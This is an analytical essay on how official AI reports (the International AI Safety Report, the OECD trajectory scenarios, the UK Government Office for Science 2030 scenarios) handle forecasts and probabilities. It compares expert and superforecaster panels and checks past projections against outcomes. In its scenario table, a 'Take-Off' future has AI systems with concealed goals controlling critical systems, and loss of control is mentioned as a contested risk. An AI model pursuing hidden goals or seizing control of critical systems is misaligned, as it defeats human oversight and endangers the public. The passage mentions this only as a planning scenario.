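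| AI's share of US electricity | 7.4% by the end of 2030 | Energy will probably not stop the growth of compute before 2030 | Support for a conditional projection |
| Self-driving vehicles | Deployment still limited in 2030 | Adoption often lags behind capability | Illustration |
| Six years of AI progress in two | 20% (AI forecasting experts), 8% (superforecasters), 18% under a condition | Experts disagree about how far AI will speed up AI research | Support for a conditional projection |
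| Biological risk, loss of control, labour, human autonomy | No panel forecast | None | Left out |

The mathematics forecast supports the most direct prediction. Bengio and colleagues write that experts forecast "major progress" in reasoning-based problem-solving by 2027–2028, and cite the FrontierMath medians as evidence. Readers can check that description against the report's technical supplement. The best models scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025.

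Scores near 100% have less room to rise, so it is fairer to compare the odds of solving a problem than the percentages. Going from 2% to 25% multiplied the odds by 16 in about a year. Going from 25% to 55% by the end of 2027 would multiply them by 3.7 in a little over two years, and reaching 75% by the end of 2030 would multiply them by another 2.5 in three years. The median expert therefore expected a marked slowdown. This finding is more interesting than "major progress" and would have helped readers choose between the OECD's scenarios of slowing and continuing progress. However, in its post on the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

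Bengio and colleagues also describe the FrontierMath problems in this forecast as "undergraduate-level". But according to their supplement, about a quarter are at International Mathematical Olympiad level, half require graduate-level knowledge and the rest are research questions. Readers who see only the main text will think the experts were predicting something much easier.

The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so the electricity forecast of 7.4% is about 35 gigawatts. That is close to the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI assumed in its study of scaling would be available for AI in American data centres in 2030. The panel members may have known that study, so the agreement is only mild confirmation. The forecast covers all AI use in the country, so it cannot show that one company could assemble the 10 gigawatts that Bengio and colleagues consider feasible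 for a single training run, though it suggests that the industry as a whole will get the power it wants.

For self-driving vehicles, the Safety Report gives the experts' reasons for forecasting limited use (cultural resistance, infrastructure requirements and regulatory pushback) but no number. People could call use limited whether these vehicles carried 5% or 30% of taxi passengers by 2030, so readers cannot later check whether the forecast was accurate.

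### An 8% chance and a 20% chance

In the pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would accelerate threefold in the next few years, with two years bringing as much progress as 2018–2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Since the experts' median was already 20%, the 18% must be either the superforecasters' figure or a combined figure for both groups. The Safety Report does not specify which, and it gives no sample sizes.

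If the figure belongs to the superforecasters, they did not rule out acceleration and would more than double their estimate of its probability if they observed the condition being met. A consistent forecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if the condition holds, can think the condition at most 44% likely (0.08/0.18). If the condition had a 20% chance, for example, the probability of acceleration without it would be 5.5%. Group medians need not follow these rules exactly.

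This is probably the section's most useful forecast for a government, because officials can watch for its condition. METR's one-month task horizon is a related measure, though it requires only a 50% success rate and mostly covers software. A department could decide in advance what it will do if AI systems start to outperform researchers on month-long projects. The Safety Report's chapter on risk management describes similar "if-then commitments", in which AI companies promise specified safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold.

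How much the disagreement between 8% and 20% matters also depends on the decision. A precaution is worth taking if the probability exceeds *C*/*L*, its cost divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss from being unprepared for an acceleration is 20 times the cost of preparing, the threshold is 5% and both groups' estimates justify the precaution. If the loss is 10 times the cost, the threshold is 10% and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. Bengio and colleagues print both numbers, so readers can make this comparison, which they could not do from the usual statement that experts disagree.

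### The risk chapters

The Safety Report uses that formula, or something close to it, for several major risks. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts considering it implausible and others considering it likely enough to merit attention. They also report that some economists predict modest effects on labour, while others predict a large fall in wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. They don't assign probabilities to any of these positions.

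The section on biological and chemical risks cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It then stresses how uncertain the effect on real-world risk is. Panel forecasts could help to estimate that effect, but the section contains none. The Forecasting Research Institute had released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* on 1 July 2025, five months before the report's evidence cut-off.

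Serious objections to putting numbers on catastrophes may explain the omission, but it seems odd given the Safety Report's own account of good practice. The report's chapter on risk management lists forecasting among the methods for identifying risks. It also lists methods for analysing them, including the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive questionnaires to reach a consensus, and risk matrices, which rank dangers by likelihood and impact. An official who tried to fill in such a matrix from the sections on biology or loss of control would find plenty about impact but almost nothing about likelihood.

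### Why experts and superforecasters differ

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the best-known comparison of the two groups, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%, a gap that hardly narrowed over months of discussion.

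The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after sharing what they knew, which suggests that they weigh the same facts differently. If the specialists had simply known facts that the superforecasters did not, sharing them should have brought the two groups closer together. Superforecasters tend to start from how often comparable things have happened, and no technology has yet caused human extinction, while specialists tend to start from how the technology works and what it could do next. Selection may also play a part, since people who worry about AI are more likely to make it their career.

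The Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025. It can raise or lower confidence in each group's general judgement, but the claims about 2100 remain untested, and no score can settle the dispute over them in time.

Combining the two medians does not resolve the dispute either. Their ordinary average is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of the odds, also a common method, gives about 1.1%. If a precaution is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1%, both averages justify taking it, but the superforecasters' median alone does not. Reporting only an average would therefore make that choice for the government without disclosing it.

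Superforecasters are not always more sceptical than experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked both groups for the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using a demanding definition that required AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That difference is negligible over such a period, and it is in the opposite direction from the gap in the tournament.

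These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an official report would be putting the date too early if it said that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050.

For FrontierMath and electricity, the Safety Report gives only the experts' medians. LEAP also surveys superforecasters, so the report could include their answers by adding one number per forecast. Because the two groups approach such questions differently, agreement between them would make a forecast more credible, while a large gap would show that the forecast depends on which group is asked.

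### Metaculus and the governments' own platforms

Metaculus, a website anyone can join, collects forecasts on AI, politics and science and publishes a combined forecast for each question. Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, the price suggests a probability of about 30%.

The Safety Report's section on capabilities by 2030 cites neither Metaculus nor any prediction market. One good reason to prefer a panel like LEAP is that its organisers choose the members and can report their professions, whereas users of a website decide for themselves whether to take part. Another is that the organisers question everyone at about the same time, which makes the result easier to describe and review.

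Forecasts on an open platform change as news arrives, which is an important advantage when the subject is AI. The evidence in the Safety Report stops in December 2025, and LEAP's questions about FrontierMath were older still when the report came out in February 2026. A report could print the panel's median alongside a dated figure from a public platform, so that readers could look up how far opinion had moved since. Both figures would need to come from the same question, because small differences in what counts as AGI, for example, can move the date by years.

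Governments have their own forecasting programmes. Since 2020 the British government has run Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials from many departments estimate probabilities for questions about world affairs. In the United States, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which grew out of a platform called INFER, invites the public to answer policy-relevant questions, some about AI.

Neither programme supplies any of the forecasts in the Safety Report's section on 2030. RAND was one of the report's reviewers, and that section cites a RAND paper on export controls, but no forecast from RAND's initiative. The Government Office for Science could presumably have asked forecasters at Cosmic Bazaar, which belongs to the same government, how likely each of the 2030 scenarios was, but it had placed that question outside the scope of the work. If British officials do receive such probabilities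 internally, the published scenarios don't include them, so nobody outside government will be able to score them in 2030.

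## Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario builders first list the forces, such as investment, new algorithms or relations between states, that could change a field by a given date. They keep the forces that are both important and hard to predict, which they call critical uncertainties. They then combine different outcomes of these uncertainties into coherent futures, write each one up as a story, and ask outside experts to check it.

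The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dated January 2024, was the first British scenario set. The office reports that more than 70 experts contributed and that the team chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and eliminated implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

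The number of scenarios in which something happens does not indicate its probability, because the experts did not vote for the five most likely futures. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario depends on a market crash, strong public opposition to AI, effective cyber defences and a shrinking American lead. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. A useful probability therefore has to refer to a broad class of futures, and the OECD's 2026 paper on AI trajectories defines such classes.

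### Four classes and nine indicators

The OECD combined a literature review and the nine interviews with standard foresight methods, such as mapping the drivers of progress. It developed four classes of scenario, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes each using its AI Capability Indicators, which rate the best systems on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The indicators are still a beta version, and the OECD calls the scores for 2030 hypothetical.

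| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
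| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores show differences that a single measure of progress would hide. If progress slows, for example, AI systems become better at language and reasoning while robots stay at their 2024 level. The four main classes assume that abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, so the OECD adds two variants of each class in which those relative rates change. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of continued progress, memory stays at level 3 and limits social interaction and problem solving. The variants of accelerated progress are artificial general intelligence, which reaches level 5 on all nine indicators, and superintelligence, which exceeds the scale on seven of them.

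The starting point is weak because the OECD says that the best systems in the stalled future closely resemble those of 2025, but gives them the scores from late 2024. In between, according to the same paper, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and overtook human experts on a test of PhD-level science. Level 2 may still have been the right problem-solving score for 2025, since problem solving covers more than exam questions, but the OECD does not say that anyone checked.

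For each class, the OECD also lists reasons for and against its plausibility and names a technology that developed in a similar way. The table gives a selection.

| Class | Evidence for | Evidence against | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | There are signs that larger models bring smaller gains than developers expected | New algorithms will probably appear, and even weak scaling should bring some improvement | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots |
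| Slows | Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times more compute than the last, which makes further scaling very expensive | The five US companies with the highest capital spending were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Antibiotics, with rapid discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and fewer afterwards |
| Continues | Compute can probably keep growing at its current rate until 2030 | AI systems may remain poor at learning from experience and solving new kinds of problem | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
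| Accelerates | AI systems already help to write software and have improved some of the algorithms used to train AI | In one trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

The analogues show that technologies can follow each of these paths, but the OECD picked each analogue because it fitted the path. To learn how often technologies stall after a decade of rapid progress, someone would have to select a large group of them by a fixed rule and count how many stalled. The result would be a rough base rate, which is where superforecasters usually start.

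The lists of evidence have a similar limitation. Evidence favours one class over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Investment of $736 billion is more likely if companies foresee large gains, so it counts against a stall at least as much as against a slowdown, but the OECD lists it only under the slowdown. Many of the other entries are possibilities, such as that reasoning skills "may fail to generalise" beyond mathematics and programming. These explain how a future could come about but do not make it more likely.

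The OECD concludes that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any" of the scenarios. This is probably true, but it would be true of a scenario with a 1% chance as well as one with a 60% chance. The conclusion also covers the variants, so the OECD has ruled out nothing between a plateau and superintelligence. Its reasons are more informative. It considers it likely that new algorithms will improve AI by 2030, and likely that further scaling will bring at least incremental gains. Together, these judgements come close to implying that a stall is improbable.

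Later evidence also makes the stalled scenario look less likely. In that scenario, the best systems of 2030 complete software tasks that take people about four hours half the time. METR's estimate for February 2026 was already 12 hours, with a lower bound of five. One measure cannot rule out a stall in AI as a whole, but if the OECD had published a probability, it could now lower it. It called a stall plausible instead, which gives readers no estimate to update.

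The OECD says its paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues also give the scenarios no probabilities in that report, and their executive summary reduces the four classes to three by treating "slow or plateau" as one possibility. The merger is reasonable in a short text, but readers who assume that the listed outcomes are about equally likely would give acceleration a 25% chance after reading the OECD paper and 33% after reading the Safety Report's summary.

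### The likelihoods that disappeared

The OECD had considered assessing likelihoods. In November 2024 its Expert Group on AI Futures discussed what to work on next. Members broadly agreed that the group's comparative advantage lay in methods such as scenario analysis, according to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2025). They also wanted a way to reflect their disagreements in publications. One expert suggested collecting everyone's opinions and presenting the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus.

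On 17 March 2025 Michael Schönstein, a German government official and one of the group's three chairs, presented a plan. According to the OECD, it had three aims:

- define a set of mutually exclusive scenarios, from a plateau to transformative advances
- identify evidence for or against the plausibility of each
- assess the relative likelihood of each scenario and its implications for policy

In the recorded discussion, participants agreed that the four proposed levels covered the range of plausible futures. They questioned the target year of 2035, because AI might advance very quickly and policymakers needed information about 2030. Several found the scenarios too linear, since the same technology could have very different effects depending on who controlled it and how governments regulated it. Others replied that the scenarios had to be narrow to be rigorous, and someone proposed starting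 with technical capabilities and adding the social context later. Experts also said that a plateau would probably imply a collapse in AI investment, which bears indirectly on likelihood. Nobody is on record as supporting or opposing the proposal to assess likelihoods.

Stuart Russell, another of the chairs, ended that part of the meeting by announcing a survey of participants to help design later workshops. The March summary is the latest on the group's OECD web page, and it reports no decision on likelihoods. The public record therefore doesn't show who dropped the idea or when.

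The published paper defines the scenarios and lists the evidence, as planned, but assigns no probabilities. It cites "the uncertainty regarding future AI trajectories" in the introduction, and adds in chapter 4 that this uncertainty makes it difficult to forecast accurately or assign likelihoods. This is a weak reason to omit probabilities, because uncertainty better justifies giving wide ranges. Even a very unsure expert can put the chance of acceleration somewhere between 5% and 40%, which still excludes some views.

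A better reason for not assigning probabilities would have been that the scenarios overlap and leave gaps. Probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The OECD says that its scenarios do not cover every plausible future and could occur on different timescales, for example if AI advanced rapidly until 2027 and then reached a plateau. Schönstein's plan had required the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, but they would also have to cover every possible outcome for their probabilities to add up to 100%.

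The OECD could avoid this problem by using its indicators. AI systems cannot be at both level 3 and level 4 in problem solving on the same date, so the OECD could ask experts which level it will assign in 2030. Someone could later score the forecasts against the level it assigned.

### From the first British set to the second

The Government Office for Science kept most of its method when it updated its scenarios in June 2026. After comments from reviewers, it separated labour displacement from adoption, because widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily put people out of work, and this brought the number of critical uncertainties to six. The office rewrote the evidence for all six, set new upper and lower bounds for 2030 and placed each scenario on a five-point scale for every uncertainty. The five new scenarios follow three capability trajectories.

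| Trajectory by 2030 | Scenario | Security | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows: AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Defences contain most harms | Losses concentrated in certain sectors and roles |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | Defences struggle to contain many harms | Considerable losses |
| Progress continues: AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | International standards keep systems mostly secure | Some losses, many new jobs |
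| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | Systems are generally safe | Widespread losses |
| Progress takes off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems | Widespread losses |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score and nearly the same description of what AI can do. But in Open Frontier, freely downloadable models have almost caught up with the best proprietary ones, so many more countries, companies and criminals benefit from AI. A department that prepared only for a given level of capability would miss this difference. The British scenarios thus include the social and political variables that several of the OECD's experts asked for in 2025.

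Scenarios can also suggest connections between events that a probability would not reveal. In Slow Burn, for instance, a market correction in 2028 shifts competition from building better models to selling cheap ones. This favours China, which has a large energy supply and manufacturing capacity, so slower technical progress could weaken the American lead.

The most important difference between the British scenarios and the OECD's is in the slowest progress they consider. AI stalls in none of the British scenarios, and even their lowest capability score stands for systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. The OECD had called a plateau plausible four months earlier. Leaving a stall out of a set of plausible futures implies a judgement that it is very unlikely, at least for planning purposes. The two documents therefore disagree about the probability of a stall, although neither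 gives a number.

The choice of scenarios also affects how threatening the future looks. The office added Augmented Growth, whose themes are entirely new, to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". This implies that the first set leaned towards futures with serious problems. This bias is sensible for stress-testing, because planners learn little about a plan from a future in which everything goes well. But anyone who took the first set as a sample of what might happen would have become too pessimistic.

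In its summary, the office sometimes draws conclusions about likelihood from the set of scenarios. It says that commercial and security pressures will drive rapid adoption "in most futures", which treats a majority of five hand-picked scenarios as evidence of likelihood. It also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the office evidently thinks this scenario less likely than not. It could have stated this instead of leaving readers to infer it.

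It has a more principled reason than the OECD for leaving out probabilities. It distinguishes risk from "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong for AI capabilities, since the office rewrote its evidence base because three years of data had changed what was plausible in 2030. The distinction applies better to global cooperation or public trust, where past measurements are a poor guide.

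### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists argued about the same omission a quarter of a century ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Like the British AI scenarios, they had no probabilities and left out new policies to deal with the problem. In its next assessment, the panel used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

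The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that a government facing this range needs to know whether 5.8 °C is about as likely as 1.4 °C or far less likely. If experts do not estimate the probabilities, he argued, people who know less will make their own assumptions. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that scientists derive probabilities from repeated observations, whereas emissions depend on social choices that people will make only once. Assigning probabilities to scenarios, they argued, would therefore present opinion as if it were measurement.

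Schneider's warning applies to the AI reports. Readers with no other information may give every listed future the same weight, and the probabilities they infer then depend on how the authors divided up the possibilities.

| What the reader weights equally | Chance that progress accelerates | Chance that progress slows or stalls |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD's four classes | 25% | 50% |
| The three outcomes in the Safety Report's summary | 33% | 33% |
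| The five British scenarios | 20% | 40% |
| The three British trajectories | 33% | 33% |

The two British rows come from the same document. If that document had included a second take-off scenario, the 20% would have become 33% without any new evidence about AI.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about repeated observation is less convincing for AI, because forecasting panels routinely give probabilities for events that can happen only once, and their organisers can score the answers over many questions. The argument from human choice is stronger. The OECD lists policy, investment and public adoption among the possible causes of all four classes, so anyone estimating the probability of one would also have to forecast what governments do after reading the report. One solution is to give probabilities that assume governments adopt no new policies. The problem is small for a single British department,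 because its budget has almost no influence on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models.

### A choice between two budgets

Suppose a department must choose whether to spend £20 million or £60 million over the next three years preparing for AI, for example by retraining staff and securing its computer systems. The table uses invented figures to show what the extra £40 million would achieve in each of the OECD's classes.

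| Outcome by 2030 | Losses that the extra £40 million prevents | Net benefit of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | £0 | −£40 million |
| Progress slows | £10 million | −£30 million |
| Progress continues | £60 million | £20 million |
| Progress accelerates | £200 million | £160 million |

Without probabilities, the department could choose the budget that it would regret least in the worst case. If it picked the smaller budget and progress accelerated, it would be £160 million worse off than with the larger one. If it picked the larger budget and progress stalled, it would have wasted only £40 million, so it would choose the larger budget. But if the report had left out acceleration, the greatest possible regret would be £20 million for the smaller budget and still £40 million for the larger one, so the department would choose the smaller. Whether the report included acceleration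 would therefore determine which budget the department chose, however unlikely acceleration was.

With equal weights for all four classes, the larger budget has an average net benefit of £27.5 million. But the OECD's interviewees mostly expected progress to slow or continue. If the department interprets this as a 50% chance of slowing, 40% of continuing and 5% for each of the extremes, the larger budget loses £1 million on average. Moving five percentage points from slowing to acceleration turns this loss into an average gain of £8.5 million. This supports Grübler and Nakicenovic, because nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of acceleration from a 10% chance, and whoever put one of these numbers in a report would in effect be choosing the budget.

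A rough probability is sometimes enough for the department. If the chance of acceleration is above 20%, the larger budget is the better choice on average, even if all the remaining probability goes to a stall, its worst case. A report could therefore settle the choice by putting the chance at one in four or higher. If it gave a range of 5% to 15%, the department would know that its choice also depends on how likely the other three futures are. If the report gives no probability, the department must still choose, and the smaller budget makes sense only if the department believes the chance of acceleration is below 20%. Schneider was right that leaving out the probabilities passes the judgement on to someone with less knowledge.

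Defenders of scenarios can reply that the department should look for a third option. It could spend £20 million now and release the other £40 million only if progress visibly accelerates. Suppose the late money prevents half the losses, £100 million, for a net benefit of £60 million. With a 5% chance of acceleration, this plan gains £3 million on average and beats both original budgets. At 25%, it gains £15 million, while spending everything at once gains £27.5 million with equal weights. Scenarios are useful for finding such a plan, but the department still needs at least a rough probability to decide whether the plan is its best option.

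Publishing the distribution of experts' answers, as suggested at the November 2024 meeting, would address much of the concern on both sides. If the OECD had asked each member of its expert group for the probability of acceleration by 2030, the department could count how many answers were above 20%. The report could label these numbers as opinions.

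## How earlier projections compare with what happened

Most official statements about the future of AI cannot be checked because they do not give a quantity and a date. According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years, which only a standstill would contradict. A year later, Bengio and colleagues concluded that developments had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the first edition. This is a weak test because that edition also allowed for slow and extremely rapid progress. The comparison also used hardly any numbers. For compute, it cited announced investments in data centres, not the size of any training run.

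The table lists statements precise enough to check. It includes forecasts from the LEAP panel as well as official projections, because the Safety Report relies on that panel.

| Statement | Source | Outcome so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs use about 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, if trends continue | *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | At least 5 times GPT-4's compute by late 2025 | Open, perhaps too fast |
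| AI completes software tasks of several hours by 2027 with 80% success, if the trend continues | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Too slow |
| The best 80% task horizon reaches 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed | Almost reached seven months early |
| 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, 75% by 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 47.6% on the original problems, about 87% on corrected ones | Too slow on the corrected problems |
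| 14% on a hard programming test in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey | Too slow |
| A few large companies dominate frontier AI over the next few years | Government Office for Science, January 2024 | Still true in June 2026 | Correct so far |
| Self-driving vehicles reach 7.3% of ride-hailing in 2027 | LEAP experts | None yet | Open |
| Generative AI assists 18% of US work hours in 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | None yet | Open |
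| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | None yet | Open |

The table may make forecasters look more cautious than they were. A forecast that something will happen in 2030 can be proved wrong before then only if it happens sooner. If the forecast was too optimistic about the pace of progress, nobody will know until 2030 has passed. A comparison made in 2026 will therefore find mostly underestimates, however good the forecasters were. Forecasts whose dates have already passed are a fairer test.

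### Forecasts whose dates have passed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters took part. Three questions asked for the best score on an AI test by June 2025. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

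| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to that from a single question, which favours the specialists by between two and four to one.

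The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median specialist expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while specialists had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be closer to the truth in this field.

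Individual forecasters did not beat simple trend extrapolation, a rule that just continued the current trend. The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but they did not clearly beat the rule either. This gives some support to official reports that project from trends. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the result partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly, whereas AI test scores are neither rare events nor slow to change.

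Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results also provide little evidence about who is right on larger matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. It also identifies one reason why test scores may not settle such disputes. Someone can expect human-level AI to take decades because they think tests are a poor measure of progress towards it, and high scores would not prove that person wrong.

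### The compute projection for 2026

The first Safety Report projects that, if recent trends continue, developers will train models with roughly 100 times more compute by the end of 2026. The baseline is "2023's most compute-intensive models" in the key information box and GPT-4 in the main text. These are the same only if GPT-4 used the most compute of any 2023 model. If it did, and the usual estimate of its compute is right, the projection is for about 2 × 10^27 operations.

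The projection is based on a rate of 4x a year, which gives a factor of about 180 by the end of 2026 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or 64 if counted from the end of 2023. Any result between these two would be a fair success for a projection of "roughly 100x".

The best official evidence so far is Bengio and colleagues' remark that the largest training runs had likely exceeded 10^26 operations, or five times GPT-4's compute. This is only a lower bound, so the largest run at the end of 2025 could have used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If it did, 4x growth in 2026 would bring the largest run to 100 times GPT-4's compute, as projected. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 implies about 2 × 10^26 operations at the end of 2025, and the same growth would then lead to only 40 times GPT-4's compute.

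It may never be clear whether the projection was correct, because outside estimates of a single model's compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the best estimate for a 2026 model were 10^27 operations, the true figure could be from 25 to 100 times GPT-4's.

The two editions' projections for 2030 are also hard to compare. The first projects 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^29 operations. Starting from 1–2 × 10^26 operations, the 125-fold growth in the second edition's key information box would give about a tenth of that, while the 3,000-fold growth in its main text would give slightly more than the first edition's figure. A government that compared only the boxes would conclude that the compute projection had been lowered sharply, although Bengio and colleagues announce no such change.

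### Several hours by 2027

The projection for task length is also imprecise about its date. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems could complete tasks of "several hours by 2027" at an 80% success rate, but a page later they give the date as 2027–2028. Either way, the projection came true early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best system's time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

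GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 26 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon in May 2026 would have been

26 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 63 minutes

The measured value was three times as long, and the trend would not have reached it until April 2027.

The gap may be smaller than that, because METR changed its set of tasks in between. The change raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same factor, the trend would start at about 40 minutes and reach about 98 minutes in May. The new model would then be about six months early instead of eleven, and the 1.5 hours measured in April would be almost exactly on the seven-month doubling trend. The evidence that progress was faster than projected therefore depends heavily on one model, and the 80% horizon is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. A result from one model is enough to show that AI can do such tasks, but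 not that the doubling time has permanently changed.

LEAP's experts seem to have had the same trend in mind. Their median forecast was a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of seven months. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours. For a horizon of eight hours, the median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Starting from the May measurement, a seven-month doubling time would lead to eight hours in early 2027. The experts' median for eight hours therefore implies a marked slowdown, and it could still prove right.

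### Why "if the trend continues" can mislead

The projection by Bengio and colleagues about 2027 is conditional, like the first edition's projection for compute, so no outcome could have proved it wrong. But officials still need a date, and they will remember 2027. A department that scheduled its preparations for that year lost between six and eleven months, even though the projection it relied on was correct. In practice, such a projection serves as a forecast that the trend will hold, but it includes no probability that anyone could score.

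The word "if" also obscures the report's choice of trend. METR had already published evidence of faster growth since 2024. Starting from 26 minutes, a seven-month doubling time leads to three hours in spring 2027, while a four-month doubling time leads to three hours in July 2026. If the report had printed both dates, readers would have known that the milestone might be less than six months away. It was reached two months before even the earlier date.

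### Mathematics and programming

The FrontierMath forecasts are harder to judge from published scores because Epoch AI changed the test. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the June 2026 version corrected 135 of about 350 problems and removed 12. Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed much the same, which suggests that the old version had marked many correct answers as wrong.

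The forecast covers the first three of FrontierMath's four difficulty tiers. GPT-5 scored about 25% in 2025. Before the correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 47.6%, presumably on these tiers, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' own figures. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 covered about three quarters of the distance from 25% to the 55% that the median expert expected by 2027. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3, well above the median expert forecast for 2030.

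Part of the rise from 47.6% to 87% comes from better models and part from better answer keys. Comparing the same model on both versions would separate the two effects. The errors may also have made the original forecast of 75% by 2030 impossible to fulfil. If the answer keys marked correct answers as wrong on most of the faulty problems, no model could have reached that score on the old version.

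OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. A model that scores this high would be very unlikely to score below 75% on the easier problems in the forecast. The result does not settle the forecast directly, because it is the company's own claim and covers a harder set of problems.

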